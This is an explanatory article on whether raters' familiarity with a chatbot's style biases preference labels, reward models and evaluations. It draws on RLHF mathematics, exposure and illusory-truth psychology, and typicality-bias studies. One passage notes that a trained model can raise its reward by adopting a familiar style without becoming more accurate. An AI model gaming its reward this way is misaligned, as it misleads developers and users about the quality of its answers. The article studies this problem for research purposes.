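# How familiarity with a model's style affects human raters and evaluators

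## What does it mean for a rater to be familiar with a model's style?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers rely on raters, who pick the better of two answers to the same prompt or score a single answer. Raters' choices help train the models and determine how they rank in many evaluations. Much of this work is paid and lasts for weeks, and raters can come to know how a particular model writes. Researchers have studied whether that familiarity changes which answers raters prefer, how good they think a text is, and whether they can tell that an AI wrote it.

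Suppose a contractor has compared several thousand pairs of answers from one family of models. A new prompt asks why a loaf collapses in the oven. Answer A has the style the contractor knows, with a one-sentence verdict, a bulleted list with bold openings, and an offer to adjust the recipe. Answer B gives the same advice in two plain paragraphs. The contractor picks A. The recorded choice is the same whether A was clearer, A was easier to read only because the contractor had seen that layout so often, or the contractor took the familiar style as a sign that the advice was sound.

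Real raters do build up this much exposure. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, collected data for an early assistant. A review of the workforce found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The listed datasets total about 162,000 comparisons, so if that share had held throughout, those 20 people would have judged an average of around 6,500 pairs each. This is only a rough estimate because the workforce changed during the project. Most of the answers came from Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models.

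### From a choice to a score

A preference label records such a choice. In Anthropic's set-up, a worker wrote a message, saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation. Lambert explains in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that workers marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Training then reduced the mark to a single bit that records which response the worker preferred, but not why.

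Companies that sell such data typically deliver it in weekly batches, over six weeks or so for a smaller contract. Developers want labels on answers from their current family of models because, as Lambert notes, different models have different patterns in their output, and training works better with labels on closely related text. Raters may therefore spend most of their hours reading text in one style.

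A reward model turns the labels into scores. Developers take a language model, add a component that outputs a single number, and fit it to the choices raters made. The usual way to do this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert sets out as follows. Let r_A and r_B be the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

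$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, A should win about 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction. During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the actual winner. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising label moves the scores more. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

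Suppose the contractor's two answers are equally good, but A's familiar style adds 0.4 to its score on this scale. A then wins 60% of the time. If B is better in substance by 0.3, A still leads by 0.1 and wins slightly more than half of the comparisons, although it is the worse answer. The 0.4 is invented, but the arithmetic shows why even a modest bonus matters. The formula does not separate the many influences on the single score, which Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists as helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the rater's psychology and the interface.

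### What a model's voice consists of

A model's style is the recurring word choices, sentence patterns, layout and tone that let a reader or a program recognise its text on any topic. If models have styles in this sense, a program should be able to name the model from the text alone. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots and tested it on answers it had not seen, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. They then retrained it with one kind of information removed at a time.

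| What the classifier received | Correct model named |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| The words alone, in random order | 88.9% |
| Layout marks alone, all other text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers summarised by another model | 58.1% |

Much of a model's recognisable style is its word choice. ChatGPT's answers favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude's favoured "according to" and "based on". But the classifier still identified the source nine times in ten after another model had reworded the answers, so part of a model's style is also what it includes, such as how much background it gives. An experimenter who rewrites an answer to remove its style may therefore leave some of it in place.

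Those were models from 2024. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current frontier models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models and asked which model wrote each, with no list of candidates. The three best, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right developer for at least 97.5% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In their explanations, they associated OpenAI's texts with hedged claims and aphorisms, Anthropic's with dry wit and quiet endings, and Google's with stacked adjectives and clichés. They almost never named the exact version of a recent model, but Opus 5.5 recognised the developer of two models released after it. This suggests that much of a developer's style carries over to its new models, and a rater's familiarity with that style could carry over too.

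Models from different companies can also have similar styles. The same three models attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that those developers trained on Claude's output.

Much of a model's recognisable style appears after pretraining. A base model has learned only from a large body of text; post-training then adds instruction data, preference labels and other material. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the two stages in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They took the openings of human texts in five genres and collected three continuations of similar length for each: the human original, one from a base model and one from its post-trained counterpart. They first measured how much the continuations overlapped with public text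 from before 2023. For every word, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the public text, then averaged the lengths. In every genre, human text overlapped most and post-trained output least.

Anand and colleagues also used AI-text detectors. Pangram, the most accurate in their tests, flagged 98.5% of post-trained outputs and 9.2% of base outputs. Part of that gap comes from the prompts, since the post-trained models received chat instructions and the base models received raw text. When both received the same raw prompt, detection rates for three post-trained models were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference labels, because post-training includes other steps, and low overlap does not mean the prose is unnatural. But the style is measurable, so a rater who reads enough of it has something definite to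 learn, though people may not learn it the way programs do.

### Three kinds of familiarity

Familiarity with conventional language comes from a lifetime of reading. Common phrasing is easier to take in, and psychologists call this felt ease processing fluency. Every fluent reader benefits from it, including people who have never used a chatbot. Researchers estimate how conventional a text is from its probability under a base model, which they call its typicality. To show that this kind of familiarity biases raters, a researcher would need to find that they consistently choose the more probable wording when two answers are equally accurate and useful. The researcher would not need to know which models the raters had used.

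Raters become familiar with a model's voice through exposure to that model, so testing the effect of familiarity requires comparing raters with different histories. Suppose one group spends two weeks reading answers in voice X, another spends two weeks on voice Y, and both then judge the same pairs. If both groups choose X 65% of the time, X is simply popular. If the first group chooses X 65% of the time and the second 52%, the 13-point gap must come from the raters, since the texts are identical. With only one group, we couldn't tell these cases apart, even if that group strongly preferred the voice it knew.

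AI judges offer a partial analogue to human familiarity, because researchers can directly measure how predictable a text is to them. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), text from a judge's own model family was about twice as probable to the judge, per word piece, as other text, and adjusting for this predictability cut the judges' preference for their own family by 61%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that AI judges had a large general preference for model-written text and no detectable extra preference for their own. The analogy with people is loose because a judge model learns what is probable from training on enormous amounts of text, while a contractor learns it from a few months of reading.

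A reader who is familiar with AI text as a category recognises the style, concludes that an AI wrote the text, and reacts to that conclusion, which may be wrong. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 82.5% of participants' answers about how they had spotted AI conversations mentioned style. To separate this reaction from the reaction to the writing itself, an experiment can keep the passage fixed and change the authorship label. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports one such test with AI models as the evaluators. They chose the AI-written passage 49.7% of the time with no labels, 39.6% when the label correctly named an AI, and 62.7% when it wrongly named a human. Since the passages were the same, the labels must have caused the difference. The same design works with human readers.

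This belief explains little in the contractor's case, because the contractor knows that an AI wrote both answers. It could matter only if one answer sounded more like a machine than the other.

A model's usual style can also differ from conventional language. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared nine frontier and near-frontier models with human writing. All nine used rare word sequences more often, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in a conversation "eating its own tail". When the researchers translated the output into Japanese and back, which keeps the meaning but replaces the wording, both features became less common in almost all of these models, so the same meaning could have been phrased more plainly. A rater new to such prose may find it hard to read, while one who reads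 it daily may find it normal. Researchers who measured only how typical the language was would predict that both raters prefer the plainer answer, and could be wrong about the experienced one.

### When a preference is a bias

A rater can reasonably prefer a familiar style. Lambert shows students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, from two different chatbots, and asks which is better. There is no right answer, and the voice is part of what the reader is judging. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang work on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' responses. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, they report that controlling for length and layout changed the site's ranking of models, but they still regard style as a real part of what people want from ordinary answers. Familiarity may even improve a rater's judgment, since someone who knows where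 a model usually puts its caveats can notice sooner that one is missing.

The preference for a familiar voice becomes a bias when it systematically shifts judgments about something else. For example, the contractor may be asked which baking answer is factually correct and choose one because it is in the voice they are used to. A rater who misremembers oven temperatures, and so makes as many mistakes in one voice as in the other, is unreliable but not biased toward either voice. Researchers can test for the bias by keeping the facts the same, changing only the voice, and checking whether verdicts on correctness shift. To attribute the shift to familiarity, they must also show that it depends on what the rater has read before.

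Much of the evidence people cite passes only the first half of that test. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying is not helpful, yet the workers often preferred responses with dead links. By the standard of honesty that was an error, and the workers could have caught it by clicking the links. But a plausible-looking link might persuade a newcomer just as easily. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical, which is a bias toward certain surface features. Neither result comes from comparing raters with more and less exposure to the model, so neither shows that familiarity was responsible.

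The best defence of the contractor is that someone who has checked many answers in a familiar voice and found them right has some reason to trust the next one. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites a similar finding about AI judges. When strong judges prefer their own output on tasks with checkable answers, most of that preference is warranted because their answers are right. Arena, which runs the voting site, similarly cautions that a positive tone may simply go along with better answers. A correlation between familiar style and winning is therefore not enough to show bias.

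However, the defence holds only on average. It fails on pairs where the response in the familiar style contains the factual error, which is where a developer most needs a careful rater. Training makes the problem worse, because once a reward model has learned to score the familiar style higher, the language model can raise its reward by adopting that style without becoming more accurate.

It is hard to choose a standard for measuring a rater's bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) examined whether AI judges' preference for markdown, the headings and bullet points common in chatbot answers, was a bias or a response to better readability. Two people judged 30 pairs and favoured the markdown side in 57% of their verdicts, while four of five AI judges almost always favoured it. The study concludes that those four are biased. The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is compatible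 with no preference. Using it as the standard also assumes that the two people had no habits of their own, though they may have been used to bullet points if they read chatbot output every day. For factual questions, a better standard is whether the answers are correct.

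## Why does repetition make things seem better or truer?

People tend to like things more after meeting them several times (the mere-exposure effect) and to believe statements more if they have read them before (the illusory truth effect). The usual explanation of both is that encountering a word, picture or claim leaves a memory trace that makes it easier to take in next time. People feel this ease, called processing fluency, without recognizing its source, and use it to answer whatever question comes next. Depending on the question, they take the ease as a sign that they like the thing, that a claim is true, or that they have seen the thing before.

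Researchers have some evidence for each step. *The role of priming in grammatical acceptability judgements* reviews studies in which readers unfamiliar with the dialect construction "the car needs washed" read it slowly at first and faster after several examples. Easy processing also seems to be mildly pleasant. *Is it all about the feeling?* (Stump, Rummel and Voss, 2021) describes an experiment in which sensors recorded people's facial muscles while they read groups of three words. When the words belonged together, which makes them easier to process, the smiling muscle became more active and the frowning muscle relaxed.

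An experiment by Jacoby and Whitehouse, cited in Duke, Fiacconi and Köhler (2014), *Parallel effects of processing fluency and positive affect on familiarity-based recognition decisions*, illustrates how ease can affect judgment. People studied a list of words and then took a memory test. Just before each test word, the experimenters flashed either the same word or a different one. When the flash lasted 50 milliseconds and people did not notice it, a matching word made them more likely to say that the test word had been on the list, even if it had not. This bias disappeared when the flash lasted 200 milliseconds. People could then see why the word came to them so easily, so they no longer mistook the ease for a memory. Psychologists call this correction discounting.

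### Repeated words

In the founding experiment on mere exposure, Zajonc (1968, *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*) showed 72 people cards with invented seven-letter words such as "nansoma" and "lokanta". Participants saw each card for about two seconds and said the word aloud. Two of the 12 words never came up, and the others came up 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. Zajonc then told participants that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each word's meaning was, on a scale from 0 to 6. Each word appeared often for some participants and rarely or never for others, so differences in how pleasant the words sounded could not be mistaken for an effect of repetition.

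The more often people had seen a word, the better they thought its meaning was. All 12 words scored higher among people who had seen them at least five times than among people who had seen them no more than twice. If repetition made no difference, the chance of this happening for all 12 would be 1 in 4,096.

Practice at pronouncing the words might have raised their ratings. A separate group rated how easy the words were to say, and the easier ones tended to have better ratings in the main experiment, with a correlation of 0.46. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with characters that looked Chinese, which people could see but not pronounce. More exposure again brought higher ratings for all but one of the characters.

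Zajonc's participants must have known that they had seen some words many times, so noticing the repetition is not enough to remove the effect. To discount the ease that comes from repetition, a person must also suspect that the repetition is influencing their judgment. A rater may recognise a model's style at once without wondering whether its familiarity makes the answers seem clearer.

Zajonc's evidence from everyday language is harder to interpret. A hundred students chose the more favourable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, and in all but 28 pairs their choice was also the more common word in print. Among ten flowers, the rose was both the best liked and the most often mentioned. But Zajonc acknowledged that people may like roses because they are common, or grow so many because they like them. The same problem arises when raters prefer wording that is probable under a base model.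 They may like it because it is familiar, or writers may use it often because it is good.

Nearly 300 studies of mere exposure followed, using drawings, photographs, music and real words. The effect does not always appear. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that one team looked for it with faces and did not find it. The researchers suggested that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on a face, but would not feel that way about judging a song.

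### Repeated claims

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, found a similar effect on belief. They gave students 60 plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and asked how certain they were that each was true or false. Few students would have known the answers; one false statement, for example, was that the capybara is the largest marsupial. The students did the task twice more at two-week intervals, with some statements repeated each time among new ones. They became more confident that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while their ratings of the other statements did not change.

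A later meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, as Hassan and Barber (2021) report in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement is rated truer than about 70% of new ones.

Most of these experiments repeated a statement three times or fewer, whereas raters meet a model's style thousands of times. Hassan and Barber extended the range. In their first experiment, 51 people rated how interesting they found trivia statements that appeared up to nine times. A week later, they rated the repeated statements at 4.49 for truth on a six-point scale and new statements at 3.76. A second experiment went up to 27 repetitions. In both, ratings kept rising, but by less and less, roughly following a logarithmic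 curve:

$$\text{truth rating} = a + b \ln(1 + n)$$

Here n is the number of earlier exposures, a is the rating of a new statement, and b sets how steep the curve is. The first exposure adds 0.69b and the 27th adds 0.036b, about a nineteenth as much. If a rater's familiarity with a voice followed the same curve, going from 3,000 answers to 6,000 would add only as much as the first answer did. No one has tested the curve that far, but it suggests that comparing experienced raters with very experienced ones could miss an effect that a comparison with newcomers would reveal.

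A statement that is easy to process can also seem truer without being repeated. Hassan and Barber cite studies in which people rated statements as truer when the type was easier to read or the speaker easier to understand.

### New text in a familiar pattern

Raters seldom read the same answer twice, but they do see the same patterns in different answers. These experiments therefore apply to raters only if seeing some examples of a pattern also makes people like new ones more. Psychologists call this the structural mere-exposure effect. *Implicit structured sequence learning* defines it as a tendency to prefer new items that follow the same rules as the old ones, regardless of their surface form.

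Gordon and Holyoak (1983) first showed this in *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect*. They made strings of letters using an artificial grammar, a small set of rules about which letters may follow which. For example, XXRR obeys the rules and XMRX breaks them. Two groups saw 16 strings that obeyed the rules, then rated how much they liked 24 new strings, half of which broke the rules. One group memorised the original strings and learned that there were rules before rating the new ones. The other group only looked at the original strings and didn't know about the rules when rating. A control group rated the new strings without having seen the original ones.

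| Group | Liking for new strings that obey the rules (1–7) | Liking for new strings that break them (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised the original strings | 4.52 | 4.03 |
| Only looked at them | 4.29 | 3.89 |
| Saw none | 3.54 | 3.67 |

The strings that obeyed the rules had no special appeal to the control group. All three groups rated the same strings, so the other two groups' preference must come from what they had seen. Exposure also raised ratings of strings that broke the rules, which were made of the same letters. Compared with the control group, people who had only looked rated the rule-breaking strings 0.22 points higher and the rule-obeying strings 0.75 points higher. If raters respond similarly, a contractor who spends weeks with one chatbot might come to like all chatbot prose slightly more, and that chatbot's prose even more.

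Gordon and Holyoak then tried grids of blue and orange squares. They showed people either a standard grid or variants made by changing the colour of some of its squares. People liked new grids steadily less the more they differed from the standard. A preliminary version with only one standard had produced no effect, so the researchers used two, because exposure effects are usually larger when the sequence is varied. This is a reason for caution in applying the result to the contractor, who may read output from one developer's models all day.

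People often learn such patterns without trying to or being able to describe them. Gordon and Holyoak cite work by Reber in which people who memorised strings learned the grammar better than people who studied the strings to work out the rules. Some of those who memorised them protested that they had learned nothing. In a later experiment, people heard tunes that followed a hidden rule: part of the melody inverted an earlier part. They could not pick out new tunes that followed the rule, but they liked those tunes more than others. A rater might similarly favour a voice without being able to describe its features.

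People learn a pattern from exposure more reliably than they come to like it. In four experiments with artificial grammars, people learned the rules every time, but whether they also preferred new strings that followed them depended on the symbols used. Letter strings are also meaningless, so people have little besides ease of processing on which to base their liking. A rater can judge an answer's content, so a small difference in ease may count for much less.

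Repetition can also affect how people judge sentences, which are closer to what raters read. *The role of priming in grammatical acceptability judgements* describes a study by Luka and Choi in which people read sentences with an unusual structure and later judged different sentences with the same structure. A single exposure made the new sentences seem more grammatical, and the effect was still present 48 hours later. But for one construction that English speakers usually reject, an earlier example improved ratings of a later one when one sentence separated them, but not when five did.

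The gains are also modest. In *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, repeating odd types of sentence raised their ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The rise came early, and ratings then levelled off well short of the top, so the sentences became more acceptable but still didn't seem good.

### Familiar wording and familiar content

The effect of repetition on belief also extends to new statements, but it seems to depend more on meaning than on wording. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020) compared exact repetition with statements that resembled an earlier one in wording but conflicted with its meaning. Exact repetition raised truth ratings, but participants rated the conflicting statements as less true than new ones, even though much of the wording was familiar. Nadarevic and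 colleagues also note that making a text easier to see, such as with clear print, has a much smaller and less reliable effect on belief than making its ideas easier to understand.

*Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) reviews similar results. People who had read a claim rated a paraphrase of it as truer, even though the paraphrase shared few words with the claim, and rated a statement that contradicted it as less true. In one experiment, people responded faster to the contradictions than to entirely new statements, yet rated the contradictions less true. Ease of processing alone would have made the contradictions seem truer, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

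Mikell and Powell ran three experiments with 1,020 participants, using pairs of statements that people could connect only by reasoning. For example, the false claim that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986 conflicts with the fact that the shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Reading the first statement in a pair changed how true people thought the second was. Mikell and Powell conclude that exposure to a claim can change what people believe, as well as how easy the claim feels to process.

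A model's voice is therefore more likely to affect whether raters like an answer than whether they think it is correct. But if the contractor has read 50 answers that blame collapsed loaves on too much rising time, the 51st may seem truer because the claim is familiar, whatever voice it is in. To measure the effect of voice alone, an experimenter has to use topics and claims that the raters have not already read about in that voice.

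### What weakens or reverses the effect

People can discount the ease that comes from repetition even when they explain it wrongly. Stump and colleagues falsely told one group that hidden images between the statements might affect their feelings. This group showed a smaller truth effect than people who had no such explanation. They apparently attributed the pleasant feeling that came from repetition to the images, so they relied on that feeling less.

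If people discount the effect of repetition only when they notice it, exposures they don't notice should have the strongest effects. Early studies supported this. *Affective discrimination of stimuli* (1980) reported that people preferred images they had seen repeatedly but too poorly to recognise. A meta-analysis of the early research found larger effects for images that people did not consciously see. In two later experiments, a 5-millisecond exposure raised liking more than a half-second one.

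However, *Exposure Is Not Enough* (de Zilva, Vu and colleagues, 2013) found that exposure raised liking only when people were aware of the images. The study used a technique that hides an image from awareness for a controlled time, and checked on every trial whether the participant had seen it. The dispute over whether awareness is necessary matters less for raters, who are always aware of the text they read, though they may not notice its influence on them.

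People can also come to treat ease of processing as a warning. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl in which people stopped taking ease as a sign of truth once they learned that every statement they had read earlier was false. In Unkelbach's account, people learn what ease means in a given setting, so they can take it as a sign of falsehood if false statements tend to be the easier ones to process. A rater who has often caught one model making smooth, confident errors might likewise learn to distrust its style.

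Repetition can also look like an attempt to persuade. Hassan and Barber cite a study by Koch and Zerback, who placed the same sentence about microcredit up to seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a lending system. Repetition made the sentence more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to influence them, and that suspicion reduced their belief.

#### Attention to accuracy

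Having to judge whether an answer is correct, as raters often do, might protect them from the effect of repetition. Bell and colleagues had 527 people read 60 claims about products, most of them labelled as advertising or as the result of a scientific study. Participants then rated the truth of these claims and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated claims as truer, and whether a claim had come from an advertisement or a study made no significant difference. In a second experiment, 519 other people judged the truth of each claim when they first read it, and they did not later rate the repeated claims as truer than new ones.

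This is encouraging for raters who check facts, but the protection probably doesn't extend to new answers. Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a claim sometimes store their verdict with it and recall that verdict when they see the claim again. A contractor who reads a new answer in a familiar style has no earlier verdict on that answer to recall. The protection can also wear off. In earlier work by Nadarevic and Erdfelder, people who had judged each statement at first reading showed no truth effect after ten minutes but did show one a week later.

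A contractor might instead remember how reliable the voice has been overall, but Bell and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on whether this would help. For half of their participants, 60% of the claims came from advertising, and for the other half only 20% did. In both experiments, the proportion did not significantly affect how true repeated claims seemed compared with new ones. In an earlier study, people had used the same proportions when they guessed where a claim came from. So people can learn how often a source is untrustworthy and still not use that knowledge when judging a claim. A rater who knows that a model makes many mistakes may likewise fail to allow for them.

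#### Delay, contrast and boredom

It is less clear how fast the effect fades. Dechêne and colleagues found that it was about as large after weeks as within a day, but they were mostly comparing different studies with different participants. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) had the same 567 participants rate repeated and new statements immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. On average, repeated statements scored 4.52 on a seven-point scale and new ones 4.14. The gap was present each time but shrank as the delay grew. This is better evidence on delay because the participants and the procedure stayed the same. Working raters see the model's style every day, so any fading would matter mainly after a break or a change of project.

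Stump and colleagues cite research in which the truth effect appeared only when people judged repeated and new statements in the same list. Ease of processing seems to influence people when some items are easier to process than others. Two answers from the same model or family are about equally familiar, so familiarity with the model's style would favour neither. It could affect the choice when the answers come from different developers' models, or when one departs from its model's usual style.

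Too much exposure can also reduce liking. A meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves from 81 articles found that, overall, liking rises with repetition and later falls, forming an upside-down U. The pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard. One explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to something as they encounter it repeatedly, until it becomes dull. Some studies have also found that repetition makes people like a thing less if they disliked it to begin with. The exposure curves come mostly from short laboratory sessions, so they don't show when a rater would tire of a chatbot's style. A study lasting weeks could measure that better.

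### When liking comes first

Liking something can also make it seem familiar. In a study by Monin that Duke and colleagues describe, people were more likely to think they had seen a face before if it was attractive. Duke and colleagues tested the link between liking and familiarity in two experiments, in which participants rated a set of faces and then tried to pick them out from new ones. The experimenters flashed a face for 33 milliseconds before each test face. In the first experiment, the flashed face was sometimes the same as the test face, which should make the test face easier to process. In the second, it was a different person who was either smiling or neutral.

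Flashing either the matching face or the smile made some participants more likely to say that a test face felt familiar, but no better at telling old faces from new. The effect appeared only in participants who were unaware of the flashes, and in the first experiment there was no effect across the whole group. This is therefore fairly weak evidence that people mistake good feeling for familiarity, though it agrees with Monin's result and with others that Duke and colleagues cite.

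If a study asks raters how familiar answers sound and finds that they prefer the familiar ones, that doesn't show that familiarity caused the preference. The voice may seem familiar because the raters like the answers. Comparing raters with known, different reading histories avoids this problem.

### Predictions for a rater who knows the voice

Suppose a contractor has spent a month working with one model and now compares its answers with those of another developer's model. If the contractor doesn't notice that practice has made the first model's style easier to read, they should rate its answers higher than a newcomer would. The difference should be larger for ratings of overall quality than for ratings of factual correctness, and most of it should appear early in the month.

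If the contractor recognises the voice and suspects that it is influencing them, they may discount how easy the answers are to read and rate them as a newcomer would. They could even give lower ratings than a newcomer, because they overcorrect, have learned to associate the voice with errors, or are tired of it.

The same person could be swayed by some familiar features and correct for others. A contractor might discount a bold heading or a stock opening, which are easy to spot, and still be swayed by sentence rhythm or the order of the model's points. The two effects could then cancel out in the contractor's average ratings. Warning raters that a style becomes easier to read with practice would help separate the two effects, because it should lower the ratings of those who hadn't noticed the influence and change little for those already correcting for it.

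## Do preference labels reward typical text, and what does training do with that?

Raters tend to choose the more typical of two answers, meaning the one more probable under a base model. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency and argued that training magnifies it until a model gives nearly the same answer every time. The evidence for the tendency is good, but it is weaker on whether familiarity causes the tendency and how much the tendency explains why chatbot answers are so similar.

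### A bonus for typical wording

Zhang and colleagues write the score of an answer y to a prompt x as a sum:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

The first term measures how well the answer does the task. In the second, π_ref(y | x) is the answer's probability under the base model, and the weight α is the strength of the typicality bias. The last term is noise that depends only on the prompt. When α is positive, the more probable of two equally useful answers scores higher.

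Estimating α requires pairs of answers that are about equally useful. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia in which people rated each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and looked at which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. To measure typicality, they computed the log-probability of each token (a word or part of one) under a base model and averaged it over the answer. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula, with ℓ standing for this average:

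$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. In these pairs, a gap of one standard deviation means that the base model gives the tokens of one answer, on average, about 1.8 times the probability it gives the tokens of the other. As the gap moves from one standard deviation below the mean to one above, the first answer's chance of winning rises by 17 percentage points with Llama, from about 41% to 59%, and by 19 points with GLM. One standard deviation corresponds to 0.35 to 0.39 on the reward scale, close to the invented bonus of 0.4 that let the contractor's worse baking answer win.

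Zhang and colleagues also analysed all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness ratings, and adjusted for the difference. The estimates were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49. But answers in this larger set differ about twice as much in typicality, so an increase of two standard deviations is larger and raises the chance of winning by 28 or 29 percentage points.

Most of the other datasets they examined have no separate correctness ratings. For these, they took 2,500 pairs from each dataset and used five smaller base models to count how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one.

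| Dataset | Source of the labels | Preferred answer was more typical (range over five base models) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

All 20 figures, from 51.6% to 61.7%, are above the 50% expected by chance. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two points, so the lowest figure is compatible with no effect. The comparison doesn't hold quality fixed, so it shows only that preferred answers tend to be more typical. That would also happen if good answers were usually typical.

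### Other reasons why typical answers win

Matching on correctness does not control for much of what makes an answer helpful. Two answers can be equally correct while one is better organised, more complete or better suited to the person asking. If the better answers also tend to be more typical, α includes the effect of that difference in quality and overstates the bias.

Length could contribute too. Raters often like fuller answers, and a base model usually predicts later tokens more easily because it has more text to go on. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had a similar problem when a one-word story, "Silence", scored as extremely surprising. They corrected for this by putting the writing prompt before each story, and they also held length fixed when measuring AI judges' preferences. Zhang and colleagues' formula accounts for the prompt, but their HelpSteer regression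 had no term for length.

Improbable text is often bad text. Nik Khah and Bahreini used a small chatbot called Zephyr to try to produce pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in how predictable they were. When they asked it for improbable stories, the results were, if anything, slightly more predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model pick unlikely words more often, made the stories less predictable but damaged them. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. They also picked the least predictable of Zephyr's ordinary stories, but some of those had broken logic.

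The two researchers read eight of these pairs without knowing which story was which, and thought the more predictable story was better in six. Eight pairs are too few to establish a rate, but they show how a rater could favour predictable text for good reasons, and why a researcher has to check that the less predictable answers in a test are still sound.

The HelpSteer estimate could also be too low. If typical wording makes an answer seem more correct, raters will give some typical answers higher correctness ratings than they deserve. Matching on those ratings pairs these answers with less typical ones that are more accurate, so the estimate leaves out part of the bias.

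GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback favour typical text about as strongly as the human labels in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues' explanation of typicality bias doesn't easily account for this, because it relies on the mere-exposure effect, processing fluency and other findings about people. GPT-4 may have learned the preference from people, but a language model can apparently favour predictable text without learning to do so from raters. Nik Khah and Bahreini found a slight preference for predictable stories in the base model OLMo-2, before any preference training, though they found none in Zephyr's base model.

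The datasets with purely human labels matter most as evidence about people, and one of them, TL;DR, shows the weakest effect of the four datasets. The HelpSteer test is stronger evidence because it at least controls for correctness. Together, these results make it likely that people slightly prefer typical text, but they can't show how much of that preference would remain if the answers were otherwise equal.

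#### Typical text and a familiar voice

Even a pure preference for typical text would not mean that raters had come to like a model's voice. Zhang and colleagues did not compare raters who had read different amounts of a model's output, so a first-day rater and a contractor with six months' experience could both have an α of 0.57.

Clark and colleagues found that frontier models use rare word sequences more often than people do, so a preference for a model's style could even lower the estimate of α. A study could therefore find no typicality bias among experienced raters even if they strongly prefer the style they know.

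Newer base models make it harder to distinguish a preference for conventional language from a preference for chatbot style, because their training text includes chatbot output. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, an online overview, ChatGPT's text is so widespread that even models without preference training imitate it. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and GLM 4.5 from 2025, so both may give chatbot-like text a higher probability than an older base model would. An apparent preference for conventional language could then partly be a preference for chatbot style. Repeating the analysis with a base model trained only on text written before ChatGPT would help separate the two.

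### How training magnifies a preference

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they reward high scores but penalise large changes from a reference model. Zhang and colleagues take the base model as the reference. For a given prompt, training then looks for the probabilities π that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

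The first part is the average reward of the model's answers. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets how heavily training penalises that movement.

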